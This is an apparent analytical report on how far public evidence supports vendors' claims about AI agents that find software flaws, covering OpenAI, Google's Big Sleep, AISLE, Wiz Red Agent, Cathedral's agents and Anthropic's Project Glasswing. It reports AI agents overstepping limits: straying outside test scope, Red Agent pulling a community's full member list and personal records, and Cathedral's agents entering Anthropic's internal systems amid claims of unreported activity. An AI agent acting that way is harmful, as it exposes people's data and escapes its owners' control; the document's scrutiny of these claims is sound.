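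OpenAI also used GPT-5.6-Cyber to attack V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model found two flaws that an attacker could combine. One made V8 skip a safety check when converting a value to a whole number, which let an attacker read or overwrite memory belonging to other objects. The other let the attacker escape the sandbox meant to contain such damage. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the flaws and reported them to Google, a competitor, which accepted the evidence and issued a fix under CVE-2026-15903.

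The bigger numbers in the same announcement are OpenAI's own counts and have no such support yet. OpenAI reports more than 400 flaws in "a popular operating system kernel" that could let an attacker gain higher privileges, three critical flaws in a database, and at least five flaws in a mobile operating system. It doesn't name the products because it is still working with partners and open-source developers to disclose and fix the flaws.

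The newest model is OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, announced on 5 November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated its cyber abilities "Critical", a threshold GPT-5.6-Cyber hadn't reached, and at first offered it only to selected Daybreak Red customers. The 948 exploits may involve fewer than 948 vulnerabilities, because several exploits can use the same flaw.

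OpenAI's most informative figures come from Patch the Planet, a part of Daybreak in which the security firm Trail of Bits helps to check findings in open-source software and prepare fixes. OpenAI's *Daybreak* gives the results at each stage:

| Stage | Number | Share of findings |
|---|---|---|
| Findings in 41 projects | 858 | 100% |
| Patches written and tested | 263 | 31% |
| Patches that maintainers accepted | 143 | 17% |

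The maintainers made the final decision and had accepted 54% of the patches. The shares are rough because one patch can fix several findings and maintainers may not have responded to some patches yet. An accepted patch may also fix an ordinary bug. Still, the 143 is a far better guide to the programme's achievements than the 858, which includes findings that nobody has yet validated.

### Big Sleep: a person checks each report

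Project Zero and the AI laboratory DeepMind, both part of Google, developed Big Sleep from an earlier experiment called Naptime. Much like a human researcher, the agent browses the source code, forms a theory about what could go wrong, writes a test input with a small Python program, and uses a debugger to watch what the target program does as it runs.

Big Sleep's first public success came in 2024, when Google's researchers gave it recent changes to SQLite, a small database built into phones, browsers and many other products. They asked it to look for similar flaws that the changes hadn't fixed. This task, called variant analysis, is easier than an open search because a past flaw suggests what to look for. Big Sleep found a memory error, and SQLite's developers fixed it the day they received the report, before the faulty code was in an official release.

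Big Sleep finds and reproduces each flaw itself, and a human expert reviews it before Google reports it. Any success rate would therefore reflect the work of both the agent and the expert, as with XBOW's bounty reports. Google hasn't published how many findings its experts reject.

Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, goes further by having a human reproduce the exploit as the last step of the harness it built in 2026. This takes longer than reading a report, but it's a stronger check because a person who runs the attack on a fresh machine should notice if the agent tested the wrong machine or relied on an unusual setting. However, the harness can't deliver confirmed findings faster than people can reproduce them.

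Google's public list of Big Sleep's reports is useful because entries can appear before anyone knows the outcome. Under a policy Google began testing in July 2025, it names the product and the report date within about a week of reporting a flaw, and publishes the technical details later. In August 2025 it announced the first 20 flaws this way, while they were still unfixed, including some in the video software FFmpeg and the image software ImageMagick.

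A CVE list contains only successes. If the finder lists every report when sending it, the list also includes reports that maintainers later reject, as long as nobody removes them. Outsiders can then calculate the reports' precision once maintainers have judged them, but they still can't calculate recall or learn how many candidates the human experts discarded.

### The SQLite flaw that attackers may have known about

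The best-known entry in Big Sleep's record is CVE-2025-6965, also in SQLite. Certain database queries could include more totals and averages than SQLite had allowed space for. Google describes the result as memory corruption. SQLite's developers describe it more mildly, as an error that could make the program read past the end of an array, and note that an attacker must already be able to run their own database commands. They fixed it in version 3.50.2, in June 2025.

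Google's threat intelligence staff had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw, but couldn't tell which one. Other Google researchers used these clues and Big Sleep to find it. In July 2025 Google said it believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

The old code and the fix are public, so anyone can confirm that the flaw existed, but outsiders can't confirm that attackers knew about it because Google hasn't released the clues. Whether the fix prevented an attack is even harder to confirm, because the attackers might have failed or given up anyway. The announcement is still unusual evidence, because most reports of a fixed flaw give no reason to think that an attacker had found it.

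The SQLite discovery is weaker evidence of what Big Sleep can find unaided, because the researchers knew that a flaw probably existed and had some idea of where to look. That makes the task closer to CyberGym's than to an open search. The discovery was still just as valuable to SQLite's users, and combining an agent with intelligence about attackers may be one of the better ways to use one.

### AISLE's twelve OpenSSL flaws

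On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL published 12 CVEs and credited AISLE's researchers with finding all 12, one jointly with a researcher from another company. OpenSSL rated one high in severity, one moderate and ten low. AISLE's staff wrote or helped write the fixes for five.

The high-severity flaw, CVE-2025-15467, was in the code for CMS messages, the format in which Agarwal's ten reviewers had endorsed a nonexistent flaw. Some of these messages include a starting value for decryption. OpenSSL copied the value into a fixed-size space without checking that it would fit, so an oversized value would overwrite adjacent memory. This happened before OpenSSL checked whether the message was genuine, so an attacker didn't need a key. The likely result was a crash, though on some systems the attacker might have been able to run code.

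One of the low-severity flaws was in a command-line tool that signs files. With certain signature methods, it signed only the first 16 megabytes and reported success, so someone could alter the rest of a large file without the same tool detecting the change. OpenSSL rated the flaw low because programs that check the whole file would reject the signature. Others on the list need an unusual configuration or can only cause a crash.

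This is strong evidence that the flaws were real, because OpenSSL's developers judged them and had no reason to flatter AISLE. It's weaker evidence of how much of the work was automated. AISLE credits an "autonomous analyzer", while OpenSSL's record lists people. Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl and praises AISLE's reports highly, describes the findings as "backed up by a team of skilled humans" in *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026). How much those people contribute isn't public.

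AISLE also found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws that received 2025 CVE numbers, according to a company statement quoted in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026). The 14 include only flaws that somebody found, so AISLE's 93% share is not its recall. If nobody else had looked, its share would have been 100%. *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* (Fort) reports that OpenSSL fixed seven more flaws in April 2026, five of which AISLE had found. Unless all seven were in new code, the earlier searches had missed some of them.

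OpenAI listed two OpenSSL flaws, and AISLE had found both, which is a very small test of AISLE's recall. The 95% interval for that recall would run from 16% to 100% if the two were a random sample of OpenSSL's flaws, but they almost certainly weren't, because flaws that one AI scanner finds are probably easier for another to find.

### What a list of CVEs leaves out

By early September 2026, AISLE listed 381 CVEs in 105 projects, 186 of them rated high or critical. By October its total had passed 500, according to *AISLE's AI Security Platform Accounts for 75% of CVEs* (2026). That is many times more than OpenAI listed for Codex Security in March, but the dates differ and OpenAI called its list a set of examples.

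A list like this gives a rough minimum for the number of flaws found, but a count of confirmed flaws isn't enough to calculate precision or recall. The table illustrates this with the 12 OpenSSL flaws and invented numbers for reports sent and flaws present.

| Reports sent to OpenSSL | Flaws present | CVEs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 12 | 80% | 75% |
| 15 | 400 | 12 | 80% | 3% |
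| 600 | 16 | 12 | 2% | 75% |
| 600 | 400 | 12 | 2% | 3% |

All four cases would produce the same public record. OpenSSL's developers would know the scanner's precision, because they would have read either 15 reports or 600, but nobody would know how many flaws were present.

AISLE has published no overall false-alarm rate, only one for a batch of 29 reports sent to curl in August 2026. It says the maintainers rejected one of them. That is an excellent result, but with so few reports, the long-run precision could be anywhere from 82% to nearly 100%. The result can't be generalised to other projects, because AISLE chose which batch to publicise and its staff may have removed weaker findings before sending it. The batch led to six CVEs for low-severity flaws soon after Codex Security had shown an empty list for curl, so an empty list from one scanner doesn't prove that the code has no flaws.

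AISLE hasn't published the pipeline behind its finds either, although it has released a small tool called Nano Analyzer, which *Finding difficult vulnerabilities with Jaya Baloo from AISLE* (Bressers, 2026) links to. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) quotes a comment by Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, that he had "no idea what Aisle is doing differently".

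### Reasons for keeping details private

Google and OpenAI both keep the details of unfixed flaws from attackers, as is normal in coordinated disclosure. OpenAI also rejects rigid disclosure deadlines because it thinks they put pressure on developers, and it prefers to agree on timing with them. Volunteers with little time may well welcome this. But without a fixed deadline, outsiders don't know when to expect the evidence for the 400 kernel flaws.

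AISLE's reasons are probably commercial. Fort argues that a specialised system matters more than the model inside it. If that's right, the pipeline is the most valuable thing AISLE owns, and the company became even more valuable to its new owner, the Canadian AI company Cohere. *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (Nichols, 2026) reported in November that Cohere had completed its purchase of AISLE.

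These are fair reasons for hiding an unfixed flaw or a trade secret, but they don't apply to totals. A company could publish how many reports it sent in a given quarter, how many the maintainers accepted, rejected or hadn't answered, and how many candidates its own staff had discarded. This wouldn't help an attacker or a competitor much. OpenAI already does part of this for Patch the Planet, and could do the same for the 11,353 serious findings in its customers' code.

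## Agents run against live company systems: Wiz Red Agent and the Cathedral intrusion

Codex Security and Big Sleep read source code and test suspected flaws on a private copy of the software, where a failed test does no damage. Other agents attack a company's live systems, as XBOW's did in its bounty campaign. A live test can find problems that don't appear in the code, such as a forgotten server or an unchanged default password. It can also delete orders, crash a website or expose customers' personal data.

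### Permission, limits and a way to stop

Before a live test, the systems' owner has to give permission and set the scope, which lists the systems the agent may attack and often the techniques it may use. Going outside the scope is more serious in a live test than in code scanning, because an agent that follows a link to another company's server may be breaking into it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that test agents had reached real companies' systems.

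Telling an agent to stay in scope isn't enough, so vendors also enforce the limits with ordinary software. Aikido, which sells testing agents, describes one that followed an application's normal behaviour towards live servers until a network block stopped the request. Aikido normally tests only staging systems, which are copies that serve no real customers. This is safer, but a staging system may have different settings from the live one and so lack some of its flaws.

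An agent can also do damage within its scope. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, instructs its Security Agent to prove a database flaw by reading the database's version number rather than deleting a table. Either action would show that the agent can run commands on the database, but reading the version number leaves the data intact.

Many products include a kill switch that lets the customer stop a test immediately. The switch can't restore a record the agent has already deleted, and it helps only if somebody notices the problem. Limits that apply before the agent acts are therefore more important.

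Three products launched in 2026 leave different amounts of this work to people, and Cobalt's leaves the most. Lagonsin (2026), in *Cobalt launches autonomous pentest for continuous testing*, reports that human testers review the plan and enforce the scope in every engagement, while an AI system decides the order of the tasks. Cobalt still recommends full human tests for deeper reviews and for companies that must satisfy a regulator.

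Picus puts most of the human control at the start. According to *Picus launches autonomous penetration testing with controls* (Lagonsin, 2026), the customer approves the scope and techniques, and fixed rules then block destructive actions whatever the agent finds. Customers who want more predictable tests can limit Picus to a library of techniques it has already tried out. The system logs every action, so the customer can check afterwards what it did.

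At Bugcrowd, software validates the findings, and human researchers join when a customer asks for a closer look at a system. SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches Savant Pathseeker for continuous agentic pentesting* (2026) quotes the company's technology chief, Braden Russell, as saying that AI "simply can't find" some flaws, including broken access controls. That claim is too strong because XBOW's agents had already found two such flaws in Spree, and Spree patched them. Bugcrowd sells access to human researchers, so it has a commercial reason to stress what they add.

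The customer's own staff largely have to check the findings themselves. The launch reports don't describe a person checking every finding before the customer receives it, whereas Google has a person check Big Sleep's reports before sending them.

### Where Wiz's 17,000 findings come from

Contrary to Russell's claim, the cloud security company Wiz says broken access controls account for 54% of what its Red Agent finds. Wiz put the agent into public preview on 22 April (Wiz, 2026) and has since made it generally available.

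Red Agent has an advantage over an outside attacker because Wiz already has records of the customer's cloud systems. It combines these records with a crawler that looks for endpoints the customer may have forgotten. The agent works out what each endpoint is supposed to do, attacks it, and adjusts its approach based on the responses. In one case, it found that an airline's booking system checked whether visitors had a valid session but not what they were allowed to see. The flaw exposed two years of passenger data and let the agent reach controls for changing bookings.

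The figure of 17,000 comes from Wiz's undated post *Introducing the Red Agent POV Series*, which opens a set of such case studies. In a month the post does not name, Red Agent ran hundreds of thousands of scans across about 1,000 environments and produced more than 17,000 "unique findings". Wiz rated over 5,500 of them high or critical.

Wiz doesn't define a finding, but its breakdown includes leaked passwords and keys, default logins, and pages that reveal personal data, as well as errors in code. These can be just as dangerous as a coding error, but they make the total hard to compare with a count of CVEs. Wiz also doesn't explain what makes a finding unique, so one missing login check that exposes ten endpoints could count as one finding or ten. Picus has a similar problem, since a single long attack can add several "attack paths" to its results.

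Wiz describes the 5,500 serious findings as "validated, multi-step attack chains". They may include leaked keys, since Wiz rates over 61% of those high or critical. If so, the description can't be literally true of every finding, because an attacker who finds a working key on a public web page has little left to do.

### How Wiz validates a finding

The check on leaked keys is probably the most reliable part of the system. Red Agent tests a leaked key with the service that issued it to find out whether the key still works and what it gives access to. The service either accepts or rejects the key, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's judgment.

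For other flaws, Wiz promises proof that the attack worked and steps for repeating it, so the customer's staff can run the attack themselves. But Wiz doesn't say whether an ordinary program or another AI agent decides if the proof is good enough. XBOW documents this for each class of flaw.

A successful attack is also weaker evidence of a flaw in access controls than of most other flaws, because the owner may have meant to allow the access. XBOW stopped using ordinary programs to check IDORs for this reason. If 54% of the findings involve access controls, that is about 9,200 cases, some of which may be pages the owner meant to be public. Wiz's knowledge of the customer's systems should help Red Agent judge what the owner intended, but Wiz hasn't published how often it judges correctly.

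Wiz's *Red Agent and Claude Opus* nevertheless claims "0 False Positives" after "an extensive testing period". It doesn't give the method, the number of findings checked or who checked them. The number matters because even if customers had checked 100 findings chosen at random and accepted them all, the 95% confidence interval for the share of false findings would still extend to 3.6%, or about 600 of the 17,000. Like XBOW's similar phrase, the claim may mean only that the attacks worked.

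The same post reports more than 3,000 high and critical risks a week, which would be nearly 13,000 a month. The post on the 17,000 findings reports about 5,500 such risks for a month. The two posts may cover different periods, or the weekly figure may count an unfixed flaw each time the agent finds it. Only the monthly post describes its findings as unique, so it is the better source for the number of separate flaws.

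### Seventeen findings per environment

The 17,000 findings across 1,000 environments average 17 per environment, of which 5.5 are high or critical. The average per customer may be different, because a large company can have several environments and Wiz doesn't say how many customers were included.

The average also doesn't show what a typical customer would see. If 50 badly neglected environments had 200 findings each, the other 950 would have only about 7 each. Wiz later reported that 70% of the organisations that switched on Red Agent during the preview discovered a high or critical flaw they hadn't known about. This figure is more informative because, if the severity ratings are right, it means most customers learned something important from the test, though Wiz doesn't explain how it established what they already knew.

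An average of 17 doesn't measure precision either, because it would rise if the agent raised more false alarms. It also depends on the customers, since the same agent will find more at careless companies.

The harm prevented is even harder to estimate, because a finding prevents harm only if the customer fixes the flaw and an attacker would otherwise have used it. If customers fixed half of the 5,500 serious flaws, the agent prevented 55 attacks if attackers would have used 2% of the fixed flaws, but only about three if they would have used 0.1%. All these rates are invented for illustration. Wiz has published nothing that shows customers fixed half the flaws or helps estimate how many attackers would have used.

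### What customers have confirmed

Wiz hasn't published how many of the 17,000 findings customers confirmed, rejected or fixed, including on its current product page, *Red Agent*. It also names no outside party that has examined the data. The findings are therefore publicly unconfirmed, although many customers have presumably confirmed theirs in private.

The best outside evidence is a few statements from named customers. Emil Vaagland, head of product security at the online marketplace company Vend, credits Red Agent with finding critical access control flaws that ordinary testing and Vend's bug bounty had missed. Vaagland would know, and a company has little to gain from admitting to such flaws. But Wiz chose which customers to quote, and Vaagland doesn't say in his statement how many findings Vend received or how many were wrong.

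Details of a flaw could help attackers and alarm a customer's clients, but totals across 1,000 environments would reveal much less. Wiz tests the same systems continuously, so it could report how many attacks stopped working within 30 days and how many findings customers dismissed. An attack can stop working without the flaw being fixed, such as when a customer shuts down the server, but these figures would still be more informative than the current total.

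An outside auditor could go further by taking a random sample of 200 findings and asking the customers about each one. The auditor would need access to confidential records but could keep them private by publishing only the percentages. A random sample would avoid the main weakness of the testimonials, which is that the vendor picks them.

Live testing also raises the question of how much proof an agent should collect. Using the first previously unknown flaw that Wiz credits to it, Red Agent got past the login of an online community and retrieved the full member list. It then checked how much else it could reach and found thousands of records with personal details. If the owner had planted a dummy account, much like XBOW's canaries, the agent could have proved the basic flaw by retrieving only that account, without exposing real members.

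The community ran on a popular platform that companies use as a service. A customer can give permission to attack its own systems, but that permission doesn't automatically cover its supplier's systems. Wiz doesn't say whether the platform's owner had agreed to the test.

### Cathedral's agents inside Anthropic

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems, also through third-party business software. The agents were working under Anthropic's bug bounty program, but the companies disagree about whether Cathedral followed the program's rules.

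Most of what the public knows about the intrusion comes from a draft of Cathedral's report, which the *Washington Post* reviewed, and from Anthropic's response. Both companies say the agents entered Anthropic's systems through third-party software and reached internal business information. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems. These held business contacts of customers and partners, and some basic records of user accounts.

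The table lists the main claims whose only source is one company. Some of the details come from 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a fuller retelling of the *Post*'s story.

| Claim | Made by | Response from the other company |
|---|---|---|
| The agents found a way to sensitive data in under 12 hours | Cathedral | Several days of direct attempts on Anthropic's own software had failed first |
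| The data included salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages | Cathedral | Access was limited to parts of the sales, human resources and IT systems |
| The findings have serious implications for national security | Cathedral | Cathedral overstates them |
| The agents reached no conversations with Claude, source code or model weights | Anthropic | None reported |
| Monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access that day | Anthropic | None reported |
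| Cathedral broke the bounty's rules by not disclosing everything it did | Anthropic | Cathedral kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good research practice |

Several of these claims are compatible, because the 12 hours could have begun when Cathedral's agents turned to the third-party software, after the failed attempts that Anthropic describes. In that case, the whole effort took several days, which is still fast, and "under 12 hours" covers only the successful route.

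In the companies' statements about the rules, Anthropic accuses Cathedral of leaving some of its activity out of its account, and Cathedral replies that it looked at as little data as possible. That reply doesn't address the accusation, because Cathedral could have read very little and still failed to report some of what its agents did. Comparing the agents' records with the logs of the systems they entered could settle much of the dispute, but neither company has published its records.

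Anthropic has an interest in saying that the agents didn't reach the model weights, but Cathedral's draft makes the statement more credible. Cathedral wanted to show that the intrusion mattered for national security, and reaching the weights would have been its strongest evidence, yet the draft, as news reports describe it, doesn't claim that the agents did so. Anthropic also says, in a statement quoted in Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), that it has no evidence of anyone else exploiting the flaws. That statement has less support because it depends on how good Anthropic's monitoring was, and Anthropic says only that it detected part of Cathedral's activity.

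Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the report at the *Post*'s request and gave the closest thing to an independent opinion. Stamos considered the problem significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, but also said every company faces risk from connected third-party software. This supports Cathedral's claim that it found something important. It doesn't settle whether Cathedral obeyed the rules, because Cathedral wrote the report and could have left things out.

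Both companies have a stake in how people see the incident. Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data. Cathedral sells AI tools for attack and defence to the US military and had raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation by July (Constantin, 2026, *Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation*). One of its founders, Gavin Kliger, was previously the Pentagon's chief data officer and reportedly took part in the Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic.

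The intrusion itself is better established than any one of Wiz's 17,000 entries, because the company that suffered it confirmed it publicly while disputing much else. But it is a single success, and Cathedral hasn't published how many other companies its agents attacked or how often they failed. It also isn't clear how much its researchers guided the agents, or whether a skilled human team would have taken longer.

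The repair is equally hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic disabled the software until the supplier confirmed a fix, then switched it back on. Other companies use the same software, so the fix may have protected them too. Cathedral says it notified the supplier but is withholding the supplier's name for security reasons, so those companies cannot tell from the public accounts whether the flaw affected them.

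## Anthropic's Project Glasswing: 23,019 candidate findings and the public record of them

Anthropic, whose systems Cathedral's agents entered, also looks for flaws in other people's software. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not release the model to the general public at first because it thought nobody yet had safeguards strong enough to stop attackers from misusing it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. The project started with about 50 partners, and Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was adding more.

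Project Glasswing's partners use the model to search their own code, while Anthropic uses it to search open-source projects, more than 1,000 of them by May. The 23,019 candidate findings come only from Anthropic's search.

Little about the partners' search is public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports more than ten thousand high or critical vulnerabilities. One passage attributes them to the partners and another to Anthropic and the partners together, so it's unclear whether the total includes open-source findings. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, including 400 of the high or critical ones. Quartz (2026) reported that the partners had to keep their findings inside the programme until May. Anthropic said the partners had asked for this restriction because they feared exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets.

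### From candidate to patch

In the open-source search, the model writes up each candidate and estimates its severity. Anthropic sends some candidates to one of six outside security firms, which reproduces the problem, decides whether it is a real flaw and rates its severity again. Someone then checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the maintainers. Anthropic's staff reviewed a small number of candidates themselves. Anthropic sends others straight to maintainers without this review, often because the maintainers have asked for everything.

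In the table, the May figures for all candidates come from Anthropic's first public dashboard. The November figures come from its current dashboard, which also counts flaws found by other Claude models.

| Stage | All candidates, 22 May | Candidates the model rated high or critical, 22 May | All candidates, 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,900 | 1,752 | 6,376 |
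| Judged real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Judged high or critical | Over 1,000 | 1,094 (62.4%) | Not given |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 530 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 175 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 75 | 629 |

The reported findings aren't a subset of those judged real, so the rows don't form a funnel. Only 467 of the 1,596 reports had been through an outside review in May, and 1,862 of 5,087 in November. The ratings for the 530 serious reports also come from different sources, since Anthropic used the model's own rating when nobody else had supplied one.

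Although 6,009 findings have passed review, only 1,862 have gone to maintainers through that route. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report everything it or the firms have confirmed. But the 6,009 include flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic doesn't publish how many fall into each group, so the number of confirmed, new flaws still waiting to be reported is unknown.

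The small number of patches in May drew criticism. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number in its update. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers had to fix them, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

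The first reason has become less important. The patched share of reported flaws rose from 6% in May to 12% in November, which is still low. Anthropic's figure of two weeks to patch a serious flaw was probably too low. If it averaged only the 75 flaws that maintainers had already patched, it left out the other 455, many of which would take longer.

### What the reviewed sample can tell us

The 90.6% and 62.4% in the table are rates among the findings that people examined. Anthropic also predicted that if the 62.4% rate holds for all 6,202 candidates that the model rated high or critical, nearly 3,900 of them are serious flaws. People had confirmed 1,094 of these, and the other 2,800 or so were an extrapolation.

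The 1,752 reviewed candidates may not be representative. Anthropic gives priority to findings that look critical or high in severity and doesn't explain how it chose among them, so it may have sent the firms the most alarming or best-documented cases first. If the sample had been random, chance would shift the total by only about 120 either way, but if the unreviewed candidates were serious only half as often as the reviewed ones, the total would be about 2,500.

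Extending the 90.8% figure to all 23,019 candidates would be much less safe. The model had rated about 92% of the reviewed candidates high or critical, compared with only 27% of all candidates. People had reviewed roughly 150 of the 16,817 less serious candidates, or under 1%. Anthropic didn't make this extrapolation in its update. Describing all 23,019 as vulnerabilities goes further still, because it assumes that every candidate is real.

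The backlog has grown since, because between May and November Claude added about 91 candidates a day while people reviewed about 27. At that pace of review, the 31,590 that remained in November would take more than three years to clear even if Claude found nothing else. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". The new service, OSS Scanner, partly avoids the bottleneck by sending unreviewed findings to maintainers who sign up.

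### What a published hash proves

Anthropic lists the hashes of its secret findings in a public ledger, so that anyone can check later whether it has changed the text. It writes up each finding as a structured document with the project, the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings. The standard function SHA-3-512 then turns the document into a 128-character string. Changing a single comma would produce a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second document with the same string. Because the ratings are part of the document, Anthropic can't lower Claude's original rating without detection after a maintainer disagrees with it.

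A matching hash also proves that the text existed by the time the hash became public, if someone other than Anthropic saved a copy of the ledger. The "date committed" beside each entry is weaker evidence. In May, Anthropic presented the hashes as a way to prove both that a finding existed and when it was committed. But according to the current dashboard, the date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than when the hash was calculated.

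Ten AI reviewers endorsed a report of an OpenSSL flaw that didn't exist. If Agarwal had hashed that report, the hash would still have matched. A hash also doesn't show whether a person or a model found a flaw.

A company could also publish hashes of a thousand guesses and later reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a hash, so outsiders can count the withdrawn entries, of which there were 419 in November. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, though, the public sees only the hash and the date. The 419 can't be read as a count of false reports because, according to Anthropic's guide to the dashboard, some withdrawals only mean that somebody edited the text, which produces a new hash and a new entry.

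The ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. It had 7,349 entries in November, so more than 30,000 candidates have no hash.

### VulnCheck's counts

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has done the most persistent outside checking. In April, VulnCheck searched the CVE catalogue for "Anthropic" and found 75 records. Thirty-five concerned flaws in Anthropic's own products and related tools. The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or their collaborators, and 28 of those were for flaws in Firefox. Only one record, for a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, was explicitly tied to Glasswing.

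That count of one was a minimum, because many credits don't name the project or the model. The record for CVE-2026-5194, a flaw in wolfSSL that let an attacker forge certificates, names only an Anthropic researcher, but Anthropic's May update attributed the discovery to Mythos Preview. By November, 11 of the 40 CVEs were on Anthropic's dashboard. Other Claude models may have found some of them, but a search of the credits in April couldn't have shown whether they did.

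Anthropic opened its public record of the findings in May, and Garrity compared it with what the company had promised. The table combines counts from the record with the patches Anthropic reported.

| 2026 | Ledger entries | Entries marked "fixed" | Patched, according to the dashboard | CVEs that VulnCheck linked to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | No ledger yet | – | – | 40 |
| June | 1,611 | 27 | 97 | – |
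| July | 1,611 | – | – | 126 |
| September | 2,736 | 202 | 421 | – |
| November | 7,349 | 217 | 629 | 442 |

Garrity's strongest criticism is that findings have passed Anthropic's own 90-day deadline. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reported ten such findings in June, with 168 more due within a month. In late July, more than 150 findings were overdue and the ledger still had its original 1,611 entries, according to Garrity's *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026). The need for secrecy doesn't explain the delay, because the deadline exists to limit secrecy. Anthropic's policy allows extensions, but the company didn't publish which findings had received one.

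The ledger finally grew around the start of September. Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered VulnCheck directly, and it hadn't replied to a request for comment when *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the latest count on 11 November. The nearest thing to a reply came five days later, when Anthropic announced its shorter deadlines and acknowledged that some serious findings were overdue. Anthropic thereby conceded Garrity's point about the deadlines, but it didn't say how many findings were late or why.

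VulnCheck's claims about fixes are weaker. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them new since September, while Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 patches, 208 more than in September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, traces the difference to the ledger's "fixed" label, which covers only 217 of the 629 patches. This is most likely because the ledger doesn't show a patched flaw as fixed until Anthropic reveals the details, which can be weeks after the patch. Anthropic added to the confusion by publishing both numbers without explaining how they fit together.

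VulnCheck also objects that the share of findings judged real rose to 94.2% while the number of duplicates on the ledger jumped from 2 to more than 1,650. Both could rise partly because Anthropic counts a duplicate as real, and partly because the duplicates seem to come mostly from findings that the outside firms never reviewed. When Anthropic removed the duplicates in November, the number of reports it had sent directly to maintainers fell, but the number sent after review did not. The 94.2% may therefore be fair for the reviewed findings, although maintainers still received the duplicates.

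Anthropic had sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without an outside review, so the 5,276 ledger entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawals can't all be validated vulnerabilities, though Poireault describes them that way. VulnCheck also points to curl, whose maintainer rejected many of the reports from OSS Scanner.

The severity ratings depend heavily on who gives them. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the ratings of ledger findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The outside firms seem to agree with Claude much more often. On the November dashboard, Claude had rated 1,430 findings high or critical, and the firms did the same for 1,373 of them (96%). But this comparison includes only reviewed findings that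 reached the ledger, and Anthropic reports serious ones first, so findings that the firms downgraded are probably underrepresented. In May, the firms had agreed on only 69% of the real flaws that the model rated high or critical.

### Why a real flaw may not appear as a credited CVE

VulnCheck's 442 CVEs are far fewer than the 6,009 findings judged real. Some of the reasons for the gap are benign, and outsiders can check some of them.

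Several flaws can share one advisory. Anthropic's dashboard lists a single advisory for the remote-desktop program FreeRDP that covers three findings. A finding can also have more than one CVE, as one in FreeBSD has two. Once the findings are public, anyone can correct a count of CVEs for these cases by matching the identifiers on the dashboard.

Maintainers may also fix a flaw without requesting a CVE. Many publish an advisory on GitHub, the site that hosts their code. Anthropic counts 503 of these advisories and 230 CVEs, although some findings have both. Other maintainers release the fix without announcing it, and outsiders don't know where to look for it until Anthropic names the project. Anthropic uses Claude to search for such fixes and may miss some.

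Credit fields are harder to correct because each CVE authority fills them in differently. Garrity searches advisories, Linux kernel changes and Anthropic's ledger by hand, which helps explain why VulnCheck's total is almost twice the 230 CVEs on the dashboard. The search still misses flaws whose records don't mention Anthropic. A flaw with shared credit can also be counted twice. One OpenSSL flaw is credited to two AISLE researchers and one from Anthropic, so it appears in both companies' totals.

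Secrecy and slow repairs probably account for much of the rest. These explanations should be testable once the deadlines pass, because each revealed finding should show when Anthropic reported the flaw and when a patch appeared. Even then, a patch that follows a report may not be a result of it, because other people were finding the same flaws. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

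Flaws in the partners' internal systems may never become checkable, because they get no CVEs and Anthropic's ledger doesn't cover them.

### Firefox: 271 flaws and three credited CVEs

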